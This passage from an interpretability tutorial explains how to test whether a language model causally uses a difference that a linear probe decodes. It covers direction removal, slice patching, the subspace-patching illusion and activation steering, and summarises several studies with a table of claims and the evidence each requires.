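The obvious direction to remove is the probe's weight vector. Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks, including transformers, older recurrent networks and Mamba, a newer recurrent design. The networks' tasks included tracking whether the number of ones so far in a binary string was odd (parity) and how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 networks.

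Jiang explains the result with a two-coordinate example. Suppose the activation contains the label $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe reads the second copy. The model's output collapses if the model also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. The label is still in the activation either way, so neither result shows whether the model depends on it.

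With only two classes, the difference between the class means is a better direction to remove. Removing it gives both classes the same average activation, so the best a logistic regression can do is output 0.5 for every example, as the earlier calculation for embedding noise showed. In Jiang's example, the difference of means points along $(1, 1)$, and removing it deletes both copies.

The researcher has to estimate this direction. In the simple model with $D = 3$ and 640 independent training activations, the estimate in the full 768 dimensions is so noisy that removing it leaves much of the real difference. The best possible accuracy on new pairs falls only from 93% to 81%. If the whole difference lies in her 64 dimensions and she estimates and removes the direction there, accuracy falls to 62%. Step 3 needs other pairs because the removal makes the two averages of the 640 training activations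 exactly equal, so a new probe trained on them would learn nothing and wouldn't reveal the remaining difference.

The alternative is to remove one probe direction after another until no new probe beats chance. Elazar and colleagues did this in their 2021 work on amnesic probing, removing properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measuring how its word predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy at decoding a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on it.

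Jiang applied the same procedure with a limit of 100 directions, in networks whose activations have 128 dimensions. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that some of the networks lost, averaged over four training runs:

| Task and network | Directions removed | Probe directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
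| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |

On parity, removing the larger subspace suggests that these networks use the information the probe detects. Removing a single direction had not made this clear, because it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. The random comparison matters because, in the bracket rows, removing 100 random directions already eliminates more than half of the transformer's above-chance accuracy. The result for 32 directions is therefore easier to interpret on that task.

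The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. On parity, a fine-tuned Pythia-160M lost 0.71 and a fine-tuned Mamba-130M lost 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random subspaces. But only 4 of 16 tests on pretrained models reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, and results varied widely between training runs. Jiang's random subspaces also match the removed ones in size but not in variance, so removing directions along which the activations vary a lot may account for some of the gap. (For single directions, Jiang did match the variance, and the random ones still did almost no damage.)

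Two more of Jiang's checks apply to the running example. The researcher's probe standardises its inputs, so she has to divide each weight by that dimension's standard deviation to get the direction in the original activations. This enlarges the weights of dimensions that barely vary, so removing the direction may change the activation very little. In the pretrained Mamba on parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one.

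The layer where a probe works best may also be the wrong place to intervene. In Pythia-160M, the probe for bracket depth peaked at 98.8% in the last layer, but removing its direction had the largest effect four layers earlier, where it lowered accuracy by 30 points.

### When random directions do more damage

Removing a probe's directions sometimes harms a model less than removing random ones. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the last one that is still open. They trained probes for nesting depth and for the distance between brackets in the nested structure, then removed the distance probe's directions from the 64-dimensional residual stream. The table gives the loss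 of accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open:

| Directions removed | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

By contrast, stopping the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014. In a templated language task where the model had to match a verb to its subject, blocking the connection between the two reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

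The model clearly needs that attention connection, but it is less clear whether it ignores distance. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the output of the last layer. If they also removed the directions there, the removal couldn't have affected the attention that finds the open bracket, because that attention had already run. When they removed the same directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses these directions, although they report no random-direction baseline for this test. The distance probe was also weak. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true distances, and their squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average.

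The difference in tasks can explain why Jiang's bracket results seem to contradict these. Jiang trained networks to output the nesting depth, so they had to represent it. A model that only predicts the next bracket doesn't need the exact depth if it can find the most recent unclosed bracket.

In the running example, the test should remove the difference before the layers that would use it. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the remaining name are in the last few layers. Removing the difference after those layers could leave the output intact even if the model had relied on it throughout.

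### Patching only the slice

Removal tests whether the model needs the difference. To test whether her 64 dimensions are enough to change the output, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and replaces only those 64 numbers at the last token with their values from the clean run. She then uses the patching formula given at the start to calculate what share of the logit difference this restores.

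That share needs a comparison. If the patch is small, its effect on the logit difference is roughly

$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i \left(x_i^{\text{clean}} - x_i^{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

where $S$ is the slice and $g_i$ is the rate at which the logit difference changes with dimension $i$. A random slice of 64 dimensions contains each of the 768 terms with probability 1/12, so on average it has a twelfth of the effect of patching the whole vector. Suppose the whole vector restores 60% (all of these figures are invented). Random slices should then average about 5%, and a slice that restores 30% would stand out. Individual random slices can vary a lot, because some terms are negative, so she should run at least a hundred.

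Patching the whole vector at the last token after the final attention layer always gives 100% recovery, because the prediction depends on nothing else. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this about their own perfect recovery at that point. Their result is informative because it shows that patching had no effect until the second layer's attention had run.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided the residual stream of GPT-2 small into subspaces and patched one at a time, in four tests on the circuit for the Mary and John task and one on another known circuit. They measured how unevenly the effect of patching was spread across subspaces, on a scale from 0 (every subspace matters equally) towards 1 (one subspace has all the effect). Subspaces from their own method averaged 0.71, while blocks of ordinary coordinates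 averaged 0.21, the same as randomly rotated blocks. A slice of 64 coordinates is therefore unlikely to contain one piece of information and little else, unless the coordinates come from a single attention head or another part with a known role.

A patch can also work without transferring the specific information being tested. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, in which a small set of attention heads seemed to be responsible for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the heads damaged the answers, a classifier could read information about the task from them, and restoring the clean activation of the most important head repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying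 the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the patch had carried over something general about the context rather than the instruction to add.

The researcher can use this control by patching her slice from the corrupted prompt of another pair. If this restores the preference for "Mary" as well as the clean patch does, the slice isn't transferring the difference she cares about. She can also patch from the clean prompt of a pair with different names. If that also restores the preference, the slice probably carries something general about repetition. If only clean patches from the same pair restore it, the slice may carry the names themselves.

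### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. In a two-dimensional example, the first dimension is 1 in clean runs and −1 in corrupted ones, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second is 0 in both, but would change the output if it moved. Patching either dimension alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal between them does, because the difference in the first dimension then shifts the second.

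We now patch along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The clean activation $(1, 0)$ has a component of 0.71 along this direction, and the corrupted activation $(-1, 0)$ has −0.71. Replacing the corrupted component with the clean one moves the corrupted activation to $(0, 1)$. The second dimension now has a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and the output changes. A researcher would conclude that she had found where the model stores the difference, although the model uses neither dimension to tell the prompts apart.

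Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some reasonable explanations would count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The risk is greatest if an algorithm searches for the direction with the largest patching effect, because it will find inactive pathways if there are any. A slice fixed in advance is safer. It also helps to compare the effect of patching the slice with that of patching the whole vector. In the example, patching both dimensions has no effect, so a slice that restores much more than the whole vector is a warning sign.

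### Steering with the probe's direction

Steering adds the probe's direction to the model's activations. If this turns wrong answers into right ones, the direction must affect the output. Roy and colleagues tested this on their seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false answers and added it at one layer, just before the model began its answer. They tried six strengths per model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected a single wrong answer.

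Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only accompany false answers without causing them, or that a single push at one layer may be too crude. A third possibility is that the model never learned the answers, in which case steering could not supply them. GPT-2 small got 13% of the questions right. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. The paper does not report how often steering changed an answer or any test with a direction known to work, so a push that was too weak or a programming error could have produced the same zeros.

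In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) ran a better-controlled version on 1,273 medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Liu focused on questions the model usually gets right when it tries several times but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning, so missing knowledge can't explain those failures. None of the 29 steering configurations reliably improved accuracy. A typical configuration changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4.

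Liu also showed that the steering code worked by using it to steer the model with a direction for refusing requests. In the conditions that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but it made at least as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers correct. Liu's probe separated these failures from other ones with 71.6% accuracy, which is only modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind.

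Removing the failure direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, with 131 answers corrected and 177 broken. Removing each of ten random directions instead changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. (Liu gives $p < 0.02$ for this comparison, but ten random directions can't give a rank-based p-value below 1/11.) Liu offers two explanations that fit equally well. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs to answer correctly, or the model may need this direction itself. In a separate test, removing three such directions didn't lower the accuracy of classifiers on held-out data, so the information remained, as in Jiang's networks.

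Liu trained a small neural network to adjust the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points ($p = 0.025$). The gain was modest and came with many broken answers, but it suggests that fixed linear steering missed something the model can use.

Successful steering can also mislead. Gao and colleagues built steering directions from multiple-choice questions in which A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then changed which letter stood for which meaning and applied the same directions. On this dataset, steering pushed the model towards the original letters more than towards the original meanings under all five new assignments. Under one of them, the letter effect was 3.07 and the meaning effect was −0.97, so steering towards "expected" made "expected" less likely. On another dataset, the meaning effect was larger, so neither result is general. The researcher should test any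 steering effect with new names and sentence patterns before describing what the direction controls.

### What a null result leaves open

If steering fails, the model may still use the difference. It may read another copy, as in Jiang's two-coordinate example, or read the difference nonlinearly. It may also have a backup. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the remaining name, other heads partly took over. Jiang also found that two tests disagreed in the late layers of the pretrained Mamba on parity. Removing the probe's direction barely hurt performance, but patching the whole activation restored 97.5% of the gap between clean and corrupted outputs.

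A low probe score doesn't show that the information is absent, either. In one of Jiang's Mamba networks, removing 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy on parity to 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the task. The information must have survived nonlinearly in that layer or reached the output by another route. Nadaf's steering experiments also succeeded in some cases where a standard method couldn't read the answer from the activations. The difference is certainly absent only where both runs have identical activations, such as at the tokens before the corruption in GPT-2.

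Quirke's clock-time example passed three tests and failed the fourth, so the researcher should match each claim to its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the difference at this layer and token | Scores on held-out pairs, with whole pairs in each fold, that beat those from shuffled labels |
| The probe reads the intended difference and not a side effect of the corruption | Better scores than text classifiers and untrained networks, and good scores on new names and sentence patterns |
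| This slice is better than most for reading the difference | A high percentile among random slices of the same size, with the slice chosen on other prompts |
| The model needs the linearly readable difference at this point | A removal that leaves a new probe at chance on fresh pairs and changes the output more than removing random subspaces of equal rank and similar variance |
| The slice is enough to change the output | A patch from the clean run that restores more than random slices do, and more than patches from other corrupted prompts |
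| The slice carries the difference in a form that works across prompts | Patches from the clean prompts of other pairs that have a similar effect |
| Adding the probe's direction corrects errors | More answers fixed than broken, a better result than random directions give, and the same effect with other wordings |
| The model doesn't use the difference | No single test is enough; complete removal at every relevant layer and token, with no change in output, makes the claim plausible |
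| The information is absent | Identical activations in the clean and corrupted runs |
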